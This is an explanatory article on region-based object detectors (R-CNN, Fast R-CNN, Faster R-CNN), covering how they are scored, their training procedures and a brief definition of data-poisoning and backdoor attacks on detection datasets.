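# Region-based convolutional networks (R-CNN) for object detection and the risks of training them on untrusted data

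## What an object detector does and how it is judged

Region-based convolutional networks, or region-based detectors, are a family of neural networks that find objects in images. Given a photograph of a street, such a network marks each car, person or traffic sign with a rectangle and names the object inside. It first picks out regions that may contain an object, then classifies each region and adjusts its rectangle. *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation* (Girshick, Donahue and colleagues, 2013) introduced the original system, R-CNN, short for "regions with CNN features" (a CNN is a convolutional neural network). Fast R-CNN and Faster R-CNN followed in 2015 and cut the computing time. "R-CNN" on its own means the 2013 system.

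R-CNN detectors learn from large collections of labelled photographs. The people who train them often neither took nor labelled the photographs themselves, which gives others a chance to tamper with the data. In 2017 researchers did this to plant a hidden behaviour in a Faster R-CNN traffic-sign detector, and a small field of research on attacks and defences has followed. Readers need to know what a detector produces and how researchers score it to understand this work.

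### From one label to a list of boxes

An image classifier gives one label, such as "dog", to a whole picture, while an object detector returns a list of detected objects. Each entry has a bounding box (a rectangle defined by the coordinates of two opposite corners), a class such as "car", and a confidence score between 0 and 1. The list may be empty or have fifty entries, and the detector must determine the number from the image.

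Having to locate objects as well as name them makes the task much harder. PASCAL VOC, a yearly competition, tested both classification and detection on the same twenty classes. In their retrospective, *The Pascal Visual Object Classes Challenge*, Everingham, Eslami and colleagues point out that a lucky guess is far less likely when the answer has to include a location.

Region-based detectors use a convolutional network, whose basic part is a filter, a small grid of weights that slides across the image. At each position the network multiplies the weights by the values underneath and adds up the products, so the result is high where the image resembles the filter's pattern. The results from many filters form a feature map, a coarse grid in which each cell holds a list of numbers describing one part of the image. Later layers apply new filters to that map, and their cells depend on increasingly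 large patches of the image. In a late layer of the network that Girshick and colleagues used, neighbouring cells correspond to points 32 pixels apart, and each cell depends on a patch of 195 by 195 pixels. The map therefore holds a lot of information about what is in the image but less precise information about where it is.

Training gradually adjusts a network's weights until its outputs on labelled examples are close to the labels. A large network needs many examples, but labelled boxes are scarce because they are slow to draw. Whole-image labels are quicker to produce. The 2012 network by Krizhevsky and colleagues that revived interest in CNNs was trained on 1.2 million images from ImageNet, a large classification dataset. Developers therefore usually train the convolutional layers on classification first (pre-training), then continue training on the smaller detection set (fine-tuning).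 The pre-trained layers that a detector reuses are called its backbone.

### Overlap and duplicates

A predicted box almost never matches the true one to the pixel, so researchers need a rule for "close enough". They use intersection over union (IoU), the area that two boxes share divided by the area that they cover together:

IoU = area(A ∩ B) / area(A ∪ B)

Suppose a predicted box and the correct box are both 100 by 100 pixels, but the prediction is 50 pixels too far to the right. They share an area of 50 × 100 = 5,000 pixels and together cover 10,000 + 10,000 − 5,000 = 15,000 pixels. The IoU is therefore 5,000 / 15,000 = 1/3, although half of each box lies inside the other. PASCAL VOC required an IoU above 0.5, so this prediction would count as wrong. For boxes of this size, the largest sideways error that passes is about 33 pixels at a threshold of 0.5, about 14 at 0.75, and under 3 at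 0.95.

Detectors also use IoU to remove duplicate boxes, in a step called non-maximum suppression (NMS). *Visual Object Detection with Deformable Part Models* (Felzenszwalb, Girshick and colleagues, 2013) explains that a detector tends to find the same object several times because boxes in slightly different positions share much of the same image evidence. R-CNN runs NMS separately for each class. It keeps the box with the highest score, deletes every box whose IoU with that box is above a set threshold, and repeats this with the highest-scoring box that remains.

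Suppose three boxes of 100 by 100 pixels, all at the same height, carry the label "car", and the limit is 0.5. Box A starts at pixel 0 and scores 0.9, box B starts at pixel 30 and scores 0.8, and box C starts at pixel 60 and scores 0.7.

- NMS keeps A, which has the highest score.
- A and B share 7,000 of 13,000 pixels, an IoU of 0.54, so B goes.
- A and C share 4,000 of 16,000 pixels, an IoU of 0.25, so C stays.

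B and C also overlap by 0.54, but this has no effect because NMS has already removed B. The output is two cars. If the photograph really shows two cars and the second one stands where B was, NMS has removed the correct box and kept a worse one. Crowded scenes cause this kind of error, and no overlap limit avoids it altogether, because a looser limit lets duplicates through. Duplicates are also errors under the VOC rules, which count five boxes on one object as one correct detection and four false ones.

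### Average precision

Researchers compare detectors by precision, the share of reported boxes that are correct, and recall, the share of real objects that the detector found. They need both because a detector can reduce one kind of error while increasing the other. For example, a detector that reports only high-confidence boxes makes few false detections but misses many objects. To plot the precision-recall curve, a researcher sorts the boxes by confidence and calculates both numbers at each step down the list.

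Say the test images contain four cats, and the detector reports five boxes labelled "cat":

| Confidence | Result | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | correct | 1/1 = 1.00 | 1/4 = 0.25 |
| 0.90 | correct | 2/2 = 1.00 | 2/4 = 0.50 |
| 0.80 | false (a dog) | 2/3 = 0.67 | 2/4 = 0.50 |
| 0.70 | correct | 3/4 = 0.75 | 3/4 = 0.75 |
| 0.40 | false (a second box on the first cat) | 3/5 = 0.60 | 3/4 = 0.75 |

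Average precision (AP) is the area under the curve of precision against recall. Each cat found adds 0.25 to recall, so the area is 0.25 × 1.00 + 0.25 × 1.00 + 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.69. The fourth cat, which the detector never found, adds nothing. Mean average precision (mAP) is the average of the AP values for all classes, and it is the main figure in nearly every paper on detection. Before 2010, the VOC organisers calculated AP from the precision at eleven fixed recall values, which gives 0.68 for these cats. Everingham and colleagues report that they switched to using every point because the old method could not distinguish between weak detectors.

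The false box in the last row of the table does not lower the detector's AP, because it comes after the last correct box. AP is higher when correct boxes rank above false ones. Anyone who puts a detector into a car has to choose one confidence threshold, and AP does not show the errors the detector makes at that threshold. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) likewise cautions that AP is useful for comparing algorithms but gives limited information about how one particular configuration performs.

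### PASCAL VOC and COCO

Most published mAP figures come from one of two datasets, and figures from one are not directly comparable with figures from the other. PASCAL VOC covers twenty classes, such as aeroplanes and potted plants, and its final edition, in 2012, had 11,540 training and validation images with 31,561 marked objects. COCO (Common Objects in Context) is much larger. *Microsoft COCO* (Lin, Maire and colleagues, 2014) describes 328,000 images with 91 categories and 2.5 million labelled objects, while *Semantic Segmentation based Scene Understanding in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) gives 80 object categories and 1.5 million objects. COCO has 7.7 objects per image, compared with 2.3 in PASCAL VOC.

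VOC and COCO also score detectors differently. VOC's mAP uses a single IoU threshold of 0.5, while COCO's main figure averages over ten thresholds, from 0.5 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05, as well as over categories. A detector that finds every object, makes no false detections, and always draws boxes with an IoU of 0.72 would score 100% under VOC's rule. Under COCO's, it would score 50%, because it would pass at five thresholds and fail at the other five. COCO also publishes separate scores for small, medium and large objects, with the limits at 32 by 32 and 96 by 96 pixels. According to *Deep Learning for Generic Object Detection* (2018), 41% of COCO's objects are small. A score of 40% on COCO may well be a better result than 70% on VOC, so readers need to know which threshold a paper's mAP uses.

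How these datasets were made matters for security. The VOC organisers took their images from Flickr, the photo-sharing site. Lin and colleagues also used Flickr, and hired workers through Amazon's Mechanical Turk to label the images. Eight workers listed the categories in each image. One worker traced the outline of each object, and three to five others judged the tracing. Only about one worker in three passed the training task for outlines. These were serious checks, but they were meant to catch careless work, which is easier than catching someone who alters an image on purpose.

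### Detection before R-CNN

Before 2013, people designed the features for the leading detectors by hand instead of having the detectors learn them. The best known of these features, the histogram of oriented gradients (HOG), divides an image into small blocks and records how strongly brightness changes in each direction within each block. The resulting feature map of edges is fairly robust to changes in lighting. The Dalal-Triggs detector, which won the PASCAL detection challenge in 2006, compared a single HOG template for the object with every position in the image at every scale and reported the good matches. This method, called a sliding window, turns detection into a very long series of yes-or-no classifications, nearly all of them on background.

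One rigid template copes badly with a cyclist who leans or a dog that lies down. The deformable part model (DPM) of Felzenszwalb, Girshick and colleagues, in *Object Detection with Discriminatively Trained Part Based Models*, keeps a coarse template for the whole object, the root, and adds finer templates for its parts, which may shift as if on springs. The score at a position is

score = root match + Σ over parts of max(part match − cost of the shift) + a constant

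where the maximum runs over all the places where that part could go. For a face, the root might capture the outline and the parts the eyes, nose and mouth. The training images need only a box around each object, since the training procedure works out the positions of the parts itself. Several such models side by side cover different views, such as a bicycle from the front and from the side. To handle the flood of background windows, training concentrates on "hard negatives", the background patches that the current model gets wrong or nearly wrong.

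DPM was the reference method in PASCAL VOC from 2008 to 2012. Teams led by Felzenszwalb were joint winners in 2008 and 2009, and the 2010 winner was a DPM with extra texture features and more use of context. After that, the method seems to have been nearing its limits. Girshick and colleagues describe progress from 2010 to 2012 as slow, with small gains from combining existing systems and varying successful ones. On the VOC 2010 test images, DPM scored 33.4% mAP and the best extension of it scored 40.4%, before R-CNN reached 53.7%. Girshick and colleagues had a reason to emphasise the slow progress because they were presenting a new method, but Girshick had helped to build DPM himself, and the organisers' own account is only slightly more favourable. Everingham and colleagues found gradual gains for most classes, weaker than those in classification.

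In their 2012 results, detection lagged far behind classification. The best classifier reached an AP of 95.0% for "person" and 75.4% for "chair", while the best detection scores were 46.1% and 19.5%. The organisers also admit that a yearly contest may hold a field back, since the safe way to do well is to improve slightly on last year's winner. The winning detector of 2012, however, replaced the sliding window with selective search, a method that proposes a limited set of candidate boxes. This left time for features that took longer to compute on each box, but those features were still hand-designed.

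### The vocabulary of attacks on training data

Learning features from data exposed detectors to a new kind of attack, data poisoning, in which an attacker alters training images or their annotations to change what the trained model does. This can create a backdoor, a behaviour that the model learns in training and that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. The trigger may be a printed pattern, an everyday object or some other condition. *BadDet* (Chan, Dong and colleagues, 2022) studies an attacker who changes a small portion of a dataset and publishes it, but has no part in the training. The victim trains as usual and gets a detector with a good mAP, because the ordinary test images do not contain the trigger.

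Studies of these attacks often report a poisoning rate and an attack success rate (ASR). The poisoning rate is the share of training images that the attacker altered; a rate of 1% on the VOC 2012 images would mean about 115 pictures. The ASR is the share of triggered cases that end as the attacker intended. If a trigger hides 180 of 200 pedestrians from the detector, the ASR is 90%. Studies differ on what they count as a case (an object or a whole image) and as a success, so ASR figures from different papers may not be comparable.

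An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered to fool a model whose training was not tampered with. It exploits a weakness left by ordinary training, whereas a backdoor is a weakness that the attacker added. Clean training data would prevent a backdoor of this kind but would not protect against adversarial examples.

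## 2013 to 2015: R-CNN and Fast R-CNN classify proposed regions

Tampered training data affects a detector only through its training procedure, and much of the procedure that region-based detectors use comes from R-CNN. R-CNN combined selective search, which proposes candidate boxes, with the image classification network of Krizhevsky and colleagues, both of which already existed in 2013. It was accurate but very slow. SPPnet (2014) and Fast R-CNN (2015) also classified proposed regions but were much faster.

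### Selective search

DPM's sliding window examined about 100,000 boxes per class, which was feasible only because its features and classifier required little computation. In *Selective Search for Object Recognition*, Uijlings, van de Sande and colleagues (2013) aimed to examine far fewer boxes.

Their method starts with an older segmentation algorithm that divides the photograph into small patches of fairly uniform appearance. It then merges them:

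1. Calculate how similar each patch is to each of its neighbours.
2. Merge the two most similar neighbours into one region, and calculate how similar the new region is to its own neighbours.
3. Repeat until the whole image is a single region.
4. Draw a box around every region that existed at any stage.

An image with 200 starting patches needs 199 merges, which makes 399 regions in all. The early merges give small boxes and the late ones give large boxes, so the list covers objects of all sizes.

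The similarity of two regions is the sum of up to four scores between 0 and 1. The colour score compares histograms, which record the share of a region's pixels in each of 25 brightness ranges per colour channel. It adds up the smaller of the two regions' values in every range, so regions with the same mix of colours score 1. The texture score compares histograms of edges in the same way. The size score favours small regions, because otherwise one growing region could absorb its neighbours one by one and leave no medium-sized boxes elsewhere. The fourth score favours regions that fit together without gaps, such as a wheel enclosed by the body of a car.

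No single merging rule works for every picture. Colour can separate two cats that have the same texture, and texture can separate a chameleon from leaves of the same colour. Uijlings and colleagues therefore run the merging several times with different settings and pool the boxes. R-CNN uses their "fast" version, which makes eight runs by combining two colour spaces, two sets of similarity scores and two sizes of starting patch. On the VOC 2007 test images, this version produced an average of 2,134 boxes per image, and 98% of the objects had at least one box with an IoU above 0.5. DPM's windows covered 93% of the objects, with nearly fifty times as many boxes for each class.

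Selective search runs on the original photograph, before any network processes it. It is not trained on the annotated boxes and does not distinguish between classes, so the detector uses the same 2,000 proposals for cats, buses and bottles.

### From a proposal to a scored box

R-CNN runs its network separately on every proposal. The network accepts only images of 227 by 227 pixels, so R-CNN stretches or squeezes each proposal to that size, which makes a standing pedestrian much too wide. Girshick and colleagues also tried keeping the proportions by cutting out a square around the proposal, but warping beat the alternatives by 3 to 5 points of mAP when the warped image included a 16-pixel border of the surroundings.

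Five convolutional layers reduce the warped image to a 6 by 6 grid with 256 numbers in each cell, 9,216 in total. Two fully connected layers, in which every output depends on every input, turn these into a list of 4,096 features. Each class has its own linear classifier, a support vector machine (SVM), which multiplies each feature by a learned weight and adds up the products to score the proposal. With the twenty VOC classes, every proposal gets twenty scores. NMS then removes the duplicates within each class.

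Computing the features takes nearly all of the running time, and the classifiers add little. Girshick and colleagues estimated that 100,000 classes would take only about ten seconds on an ordinary processor, because all classes share the same 4,096 features.

Girshick and colleagues had considered sliding the network across the image instead of using region proposals. Researchers had detected faces and pedestrians this way for two decades, typically with networks that had only two convolutional layers and so kept their feature maps fairly detailed. R-CNN's network has five, and its last feature map is too coarse to show exactly where an object begins and ends. With proposals, selective search supplies the position, so the network only has to recognise what is there. Another option was to predict box coordinates directly from the whole image, but a system of this kind by Szegedy and colleagues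 had reached only 30.5% mAP on VOC 2007, compared with R-CNN's eventual 58.5%.

### Correcting the box

Selective search follows colours and textures, and these do not always end where the object ends. When Girshick and colleagues sorted R-CNN's false detections by type, badly placed boxes on real objects were the main problem. They added a correction step, bounding-box regression, which predicts four numbers from the convolutional features of the proposal. If the proposal has its centre at (Pₓ, P_y), width P_w and height P_h, the corrected box has

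- centre x = Pₓ + P_w · dₓ
- centre y = P_y + P_h · d_y
- width = P_w · exp(d_w)
- height = P_h · exp(d_h)

where dₓ, d_y, d_w and d_h are the predicted numbers. Take a proposal 100 pixels wide and 200 high with its centre at (300, 250). If the regression predicts 0.1, −0.05, 0.2 and 0, the centre moves to (310, 240), the width grows to 122 pixels and the height stays the same.

The shifts are fractions of the proposal's size, so a nearby car and a distant one that are off by the same proportion need the same correction. The exponential keeps width and height positive. Each class has its own regression, trained only on proposals whose IoU with a true box is above 0.6. Proposals that barely touch an object contain too little information about its location for the regression to learn from. Applying the correction a second time brought no further improvement.

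### How R-CNN learns from annotated boxes

Training begins with a network that already classifies ImageNet photographs into 1,000 categories. Girshick and colleagues replace its last layer with one that has an output for each object class and one for background, then continue training on warped proposals, a stage called fine-tuning. Each training step uses a batch of 128 proposals, 32 showing objects and 96 showing background. Most proposals show no object, so a random batch would contain very few that do.

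The annotators drew boxes around objects, not around proposals, so R-CNN needs a rule for labelling the proposals. In fine-tuning, a proposal takes the class of the true box that it overlaps most if their IoU is at least 0.5, and otherwise counts as background. The SVMs, which come next, follow a stricter rule. For a photograph with one annotated dog, the labels are:

| Region | Label in fine-tuning | Label for the dog SVM |
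|---|---|---|
| the annotated box itself | dog | dog |
| proposal with IoU of 0.5 or more | dog | not used |
| proposal with IoU from 0.3 to 0.5 | background | not used |
| proposal with IoU below 0.3 | background | not a dog |

The limit of 0.3 makes a surprising difference. Raising it to 0.5 cost 5 points of mAP, and lowering it to 0 cost 4.

R-CNN has two labeling rules partly for historical reasons. The SVM rule came first, when R-CNN had no fine-tuning, and it gave much worse results when Girshick and colleagues tried it for fine-tuning as well. They suspect that fine-tuning a whole network requires more examples than the annotated boxes provide. Accepting every proposal with an IoU of at least 0.5 gives about thirty times as many object examples, but the network then gets the same label for a loose box as for a tight one, so it does not learn to prefer the tight one.

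The SVMs make up for some of this, and their training also focuses on hard negatives, as DPM's did. When Girshick and colleagues dropped the SVMs and used the fine-tuned network's own class probabilities, mAP on VOC 2007 fell from 54.2% to 50.9%. They guessed that better fine-tuning could close the gap, and Fast R-CNN later did.

### Where the accuracy came from

On VOC 2010, R-CNN scored 53.7%, compared with 35.1% for an earlier detector by Uijlings and colleagues that used the same kind of proposals. Their detector described each box with 360,000 hand-designed features, while R-CNN used 4,096 learned ones. R-CNN scored 50.2% without box regression, so the learned features and their classifiers account for about 15 points of the improvement.

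The VOC 2007 results show what each step added:

| System | mAP on VOC 2007 |
|---|---|
| DPM | 33.7% |
| R-CNN, pre-trained network without fine-tuning | 46.2% |
| with fine-tuning | 54.2% |
| with fine-tuning and box regression | 58.5% |
| the same, with the larger VGG16 network | 66.0% |

VGG16, a 16-layer network by Simonyan and Zisserman, raised accuracy by 7.5 points but took about seven times as long to run.

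The network reached 46.2% even though it had never trained on a VOC image, but its pre-training on ImageNet mattered a great deal. *Spatial Pyramid Pooling in Deep Convolutional Networks for Visual Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2014) compared two sources of pre-training data for a similar detector. Its convolutional features gave 43.0% mAP on VOC 2007 after pre-training on the ImageNet classification images, but 32.7% after pre-training on a detection dataset with a third as many images and a fifth as many categories.

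Girshick and colleagues also checked whether ImageNet contained VOC test images, since many images in both datasets came from Flickr. They found 38 near-duplicates among the 4,952 test images of VOC 2007, too few to explain the results.

### The comparison with OverFeat

R-CNN's main rival, *OverFeat* (Sermanet, Eigen and colleagues, 2013), used a sliding window. Convolutional filters already slide across the image, so when the network runs on a large photograph, neighbouring windows share most of the computation. The basic version gave one prediction for every 36 pixels, which was too coarse. OverFeat repeated the last pooling step at nine slightly different offsets to get one for every 12 pixels. It ran the network at six image sizes, and a second set of layers predicted a box at each position. OverFeat averaged overlapping boxes instead of deleting them and added up their scores, so a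 location with many matching boxes got high confidence.

OverFeat came third in the 200-class detection contest of the 2013 ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge (ILSVRC), with 19.4% mAP. After the contest, longer training and more context raised this to 24.3%, the best result at the time. R-CNN then reached 31.4%, but OverFeat was about nine times faster, at roughly two seconds per image.

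R-CNN and OverFeat differ in too many other ways to conclude that proposals are better than sliding windows. Girshick and colleagues describe OverFeat as roughly a special case of R-CNN, with a regular grid of squares as its proposals, and say that the differences in training may be important. Their results support this. They split the ILSVRC validation images in two and tested on one half, where scores were close to those on the official test set. Without box regression, R-CNN scored 24.1% before fine-tuning, about the same as OverFeat, and 29.7% after. The fine-tuning data included the other half of the validation images, which resemble the test images more closely than the training set does. Sermanet and colleagues had not fine-tuned OverFeat on validation images, and estimated that doing so would add about one point.

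Sermanet and colleagues accepted that proposals might help OverFeat too, by removing unlikely locations before they could produce false detections. Selective search found 91.6% of the objects in this dataset, a smaller share than in VOC, so R-CNN had no well-placed proposal for about one object in twelve.

### SPPnet: one feature map per image

R-CNN took 13 seconds per image on a graphics processor (GPU) with the Krizhevsky network, including selective search, and 47 seconds with VGG16. Training was also slow, because the SVMs and box regressions learned from features stored on disk. Computing these features with VGG16 for the 5,000 training images of VOC 2007 took two and a half days of GPU time, and storing them took hundreds of gigabytes.

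The cause is that the 2,000 proposals overlap heavily, and R-CNN processes the same part of the photograph again for every proposal that contains it. In total, it processes 2,000 images of 227 by 227 pixels, or 103 million pixels. Kaiming He and colleagues instead ran the convolutional layers once on the whole photograph, then cut the proposals out of the feature map. They enlarged the photograph to 688 pixels on its shorter side, so one of typical shape has about 630,000 pixels.

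The cut-out pieces have different sizes, but the fully connected layers need an input of fixed length. Spatial pyramid pooling solves this by dividing each piece into a grid with a fixed number of bins, which stretch or shrink with the piece, and keeping the highest value in each bin for each channel. SPPnet uses four grids, of 1 by 1, 2 by 2, 3 by 3 and 6 by 6 bins, or 50 bins in total. With 256 channels in the feature map, every proposal yields 12,800 numbers whatever its shape, so no warping is necessary.

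Kaiming He and colleagues timed R-CNN and SPPnet with the same pre-trained network. R-CNN took 14.46 seconds per image to compute features, and SPPnet took 0.142 seconds, making it 102 times faster. SPPnet's mAP on VOC 2007 was slightly lower, at 58.0% against 59.2%. When they ran SPPnet at five image sizes, it matched R-CNN's mAP and was still 38 times faster.

A region cut from the feature map differs slightly from a feature map computed from the cropped image. Each cell depends on a large patch of the photograph, so cells near the region's edge also contain information from outside the proposal. Kaiming He and colleagues attribute SPPnet's weaker results before fine-tuning to this difference, which fine-tuning resolved, because the network's fully connected layers had learned from cropped images.

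SPPnet's more lasting limitation was that fine-tuning updated only its fully connected layers and left the convolutional layers unchanged from ImageNet training. This did little harm with a small network, but with VGG16, SPPnet scored 63.1% on VOC 2007, compared with R-CNN's 66.0%.

### Fast R-CNN and RoI pooling

*Fast R-CNN* (Girshick, 2015) kept the shared feature map but made it possible to train nearly the whole network at once. The detector takes a photograph and its selective search proposals as input. The convolutional layers compute the feature map from the photograph, and each proposal becomes a region of interest (RoI), a rectangle on that map. RoI pooling reduces every RoI to the same size, and the detection head then classifies it and corrects its box.

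RoI pooling is spatial pyramid pooling with a single grid, which for VGG16 has 7 by 7 bins. Consider an RoI that is 14 cells high and 21 cells wide. Each bin covers 14 / 7 = 2 rows and 21 / 7 = 3 columns, so it contains six values. If the six values in the top left bin are

0.1  0.7  0.2
0.0  0.3  0.4

then the output for that bin is 0.7. The same happens in the other 48 bins, and the 294 values become 49. RoI pooling treats each of VGG16's 512 channels separately, so the RoI ends up as 7 × 7 × 512 = 25,088 numbers.

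Most RoIs do not divide so evenly. If the region were 20 cells wide, each bin would be 2.86 columns wide. Fast R-CNN uses SPPnet's rule, which rounds the left edge of each bin down and the right edge up. The first three bins then cover columns 1 to 3, 3 to 6 and 6 to 9, so neighbouring bins share a column. Fast R-CNN also rounds the corners of the proposal to whole cells, which are 16 pixels apart in the enlarged image. These shifts hardly affect classification, but they make an object's exact outline harder to recover. A later method, RoIAlign, avoids the rounding.

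The detection head starts with the fully connected layers of VGG16 and ends in two parallel output layers. One uses a softmax, in place of R-CNN's SVMs, to give each class and background a probability, with the probabilities adding up to 1. The other gives four box corrections for each class, in the same form as R-CNN's. NMS then removes duplicates as before.

### One loss for class and box

Training a network means reducing its loss, a number that measures how wrong its outputs are. R-CNN had separate training stages for the network, the SVMs and the box regressions. Fast R-CNN has one loss for each RoI that covers both the class and the box:

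L = −log p_u + λ · [u ≥ 1] · Σ smooth_L1(tᵢ − vᵢ)

Here u is the correct class, with 0 for background, and p_u is the network's predicted probability for that class. The four numbers tᵢ are the predicted box corrections for class u, and the vᵢ are the correct ones. The bracket equals 1 for objects and 0 for background, because a background region has no correct box. The factor λ balances the two parts, and Girshick used λ = 1 throughout.

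The function for the box errors is

smooth_L1(x) = 0.5x² if |x| < 1, and |x| − 0.5 otherwise.

Suppose the RoI shows a car, the network gives "car" a probability of 0.8, and the four corrections are off by 0.1, 0, 0.2 and 0.1. The class part is −log 0.8 = 0.22 and the box part is 0.5 × (0.01 + 0 + 0.04 + 0.01) = 0.03, so the loss is 0.25. If the same RoI were background, the loss would include only the class part.

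R-CNN and SPPnet used the squared error for boxes. An error of 10 gives a squared error of 100 but a smooth L1 loss of only 9.5. With squared error, a few badly wrong boxes can produce adjustments so large that training breaks down unless someone chooses the step size carefully. Smooth L1 limits the influence of these boxes because its slope is constant for errors larger than 1.

Training the two tasks together also improved accuracy. With VGG16, Girshick first trained a network on classes alone, then froze it and trained the box corrections separately, which gave 64.0% mAP on VOC 2007. Joint training gave 66.9%. With the box corrections switched off during testing, the jointly trained network scored 63.4%, compared with 62.6% for a network trained only to classify.

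### Which regions enter a training batch

SPPnet kept its convolutional layers fixed because training them would have been very slow. Its batches, like R-CNN's, contained 128 regions that usually came from 128 different photographs. The features of one region can depend on nearly the whole photograph, so each training step would have processed 128 photographs almost in full. Girshick instead took only two photographs per step and 64 RoIs from each. RoIs from the same photograph share a feature map, so a step needs about one sixty-fourth of the computation. The network needed fewer steps than R-CNN did, although he had worried that such similar examples might slow down learning.

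Of the 64 RoIs in a full sample, 16 (25%) are objects and 48 are background regions. An object RoI must have an IoU of at least 0.5 with an annotated box. Background RoIs come only from proposals whose highest IoU with any annotated box is at least 0.1 but below 0.5, a range that Girshick took from SPPnet.

Imagine a photograph with one annotated car, 100 by 100 pixels, and three proposals of the same size to its right:

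- A proposal 30 pixels away has an IoU of 0.54 and counts as a car.
- A proposal 50 pixels away has an IoU of 0.33 and counts as background, although half of it shows the car.
- A proposal 90 pixels away has an IoU of 0.05 and never enters the batch.

Most of the sky and road is therefore absent from the background examples. Girshick thinks that the lower limit acts as a rough substitute for searching for hard negatives, since a detector is likely to confuse an object with regions that contain part of it. The limit also excludes an unannotated object from training if it is far from any annotated one, which affects attacks that delete annotations. R-CNN's fine-tuning used proposals on such an object as background examples.

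During training, corrections to the network's weights pass backwards from the detection head through RoI pooling to the convolutional layers. Only the highest value in each bin affects the output, so only the cell that held it receives a correction. If a cell supplied the highest value for several bins or several overlapping RoIs, its corrections add up. Girshick froze all thirteen convolutional layers of VGG16 to test whether training them mattered, and mAP fell from 66.9% to 61.4%. The earliest layers could stay frozen with little loss, so he trained only the upper nine.

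### Speed and accuracy

Girshick compared the three systems using VGG16 on VOC 2007:

| | R-CNN | SPPnet | Fast R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training time | 84 hours | 25.5 hours | 9.5 hours |
| Time per test image, without proposals | 47 s | 2.3 s | 0.32 s |
| mAP | 66.0% | 63.1% | 66.9% |

Fast R-CNN was 146 times faster than R-CNN on test images. It spent so little time on convolutions that the fully connected layers, which still ran once per proposal, took up 45% of its running time. Girshick used truncated singular value decomposition to closely approximate each of their large weight matrices as the product of two smaller ones. The largest matrix shrank from 103 million weights to 30 million. This reduced the time per image to 0.22 seconds, 213 times faster than R-CNN, and lowered mAP by 0.3 points.

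These speedup factors exclude the time spent on selective search. Kaiming He and colleagues estimated that it takes one to two seconds per image, and Uijlings and colleagues measured 3.79 seconds. If it takes two seconds, Fast R-CNN needs about 2.3 seconds per image in total, and its speedup over R-CNN falls from 146 times to about 20 times.

Fast R-CNN was more accurate than R-CNN only with the large VGG16 network, and then by less than a point. With the small network from the original R-CNN, it scored 57.1% to R-CNN's 58.5%, and with a medium-sized network it scored 59.2% to R-CNN's 60.2%. Its main achievement was to make large networks practical without losing accuracy. Girshick also raised its mAP from 66.9% to 70.0% by adding the VOC 2012 training images, which roughly tripled the training set.

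Girshick also tested whether Fast R-CNN still needed SVMs. With VGG16, it scored 66.8% when SVMs were added and 66.9% with the softmax alone, so R-CNN's extra stage was no longer needed. On COCO, a first attempt scored 35.9% under the VOC rule and 19.7% under COCO's stricter one, which suggests that many of its boxes were only roughly in place.

### Are proposals more than a way to save time?

Faster training let Girshick test whether proposals only save time, a question that the comparison with OverFeat had left open. If they do, adding more should never reduce accuracy. He retrained the medium-sized network with 1,000 to 10,000 selective search proposals per image, and mAP rose at first and then fell slightly.

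He then replaced selective search with about 45,000 boxes per image, spread evenly over positions, sizes and shapes as in a sliding window. The score dropped to 52.9%. Replacing each selective search proposal with the nearest of these boxes lowered the score by only about one point, so the boxes themselves were good enough. The drop came from the tens of thousands of other boxes, each of which could produce a false detection. With SVMs trained on hard negatives, the score was even lower, at 49.3%.

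This comparison is better evidence for proposals than the ILSVRC results, because the network and the dataset stayed the same. It still covers only one network and one training method, and Girshick left open the possibility that someone would find a way to make dense boxes work as well as proposals.

Selective search was now the slowest part of the detector and the only part that did not learn from data. Kaiming He and colleagues had tried a faster method, EdgeBoxes, which took about 0.2 seconds per image and brought SPPnet's total to half a second. When they used EdgeBoxes for testing but not for training, mAP before box regression fell from 55.2% to 52.8%. When they trained on proposals from both methods, mAP rose to 56.3%, partly because the detector had more training examples. Later in 2015, Faster R-CNN replaced these separate methods with a region proposal network (RPN), which learns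 to propose regions from the detector's own feature map.

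## 2015: Faster R-CNN learns to propose its own regions

Fast R-CNN's bottleneck was selective search, which took about two seconds per image on an ordinary processor (CPU). Rewriting it for a GPU could have made it faster, but Shaoqing Ren, Kaiming He, Ross Girshick and Jian Sun saw a better option in reusing the feature map that the detector already computes. Their Faster R-CNN has a region proposal network (RPN) that learns from the annotated boxes to propose regions from that map, which adds about 10 milliseconds per image.

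The rest of the detector is almost unchanged from Fast R-CNN. Faster R-CNN first appeared at the machine learning conference NeurIPS, which gave it a Test of Time Award ten years later, when it had more than 56,700 citations (NeurIPS, 2025). According to the award notice, it was the first detector to replace hand-made proposals with a fully learnable two-stage pipeline.

### Nine anchors at every position

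The RPN slides a window of 3 by 3 cells over the backbone's last feature map. With VGG16, the window covers 3 × 3 × 512 = 4,608 numbers, and a convolutional layer turns them into 512 features. One small output layer uses these features to predict whether each of several boxes centred on the window contains an object of any class, and another uses them to predict how to correct each box.

These reference boxes, called anchors, have fixed sizes and shapes. Faster R-CNN uses nine at each position, combining three areas (128², 256² and 512² pixels) with three width-to-height ratios (1:1, 2:1 and 1:2). The three smallest anchors measure 128 by 128, 181 by 91 and 91 by 181 pixels. All sizes refer to the resized photograph, whose shorter side is 600 pixels.

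Each anchor gets two scores, for "object" and "no object", which a softmax turns into a probability. It also gets four offsets in the same form as R-CNN's box corrections, so the RPN outputs 9 × (2 + 4) = 54 numbers per position. A photograph of 1,000 by 600 pixels gives a feature map of roughly 60 by 40 cells, or about 2,400 positions and 21,600 anchors.

DPM and OverFeat handled objects of different sizes by processing the image at several scales. The RPN processes it once, and the anchors cover the range of sizes. The largest anchors are bigger than the 228-by-228-pixel patch that the window's output depends on, but the network can still roughly estimate where a large object, such as a bus, ends from its middle.

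The idea had forerunners. *A Brief History of Visual Object Detection*, the slides for an award talk by Ren, He and colleagues (2025), lists a sliding network from 1991 and MultiBox, a 2014 system that also predicted proposals with a neural network. MultiBox's developers used clustering to obtain 800 reference boxes, each with its own position in the image, so if an object moved, its proposal could change unpredictably. The RPN uses the same weights and the same nine shapes everywhere, so an object that moves by one cell gets the same proposal one cell further on. This also keeps the RPN's output layers small, at about 28,000 weights with VGG16, compared with 6.1 million in MultiBox's output layer. Ren's team expected the smaller size to reduce overfitting on small datasets such as PASCAL VOC.

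### Which anchors count as objects

As R-CNN did with proposals, the training procedure labels each anchor by its IoU with the annotated boxes:

- An anchor is positive if its IoU with any annotated box is above 0.7.
- The anchor with the highest IoU for a given annotated box is also positive, even if that IoU is below 0.7.
- An anchor is negative if its IoU is below 0.3 with every annotated box, unless the previous rule makes it positive.
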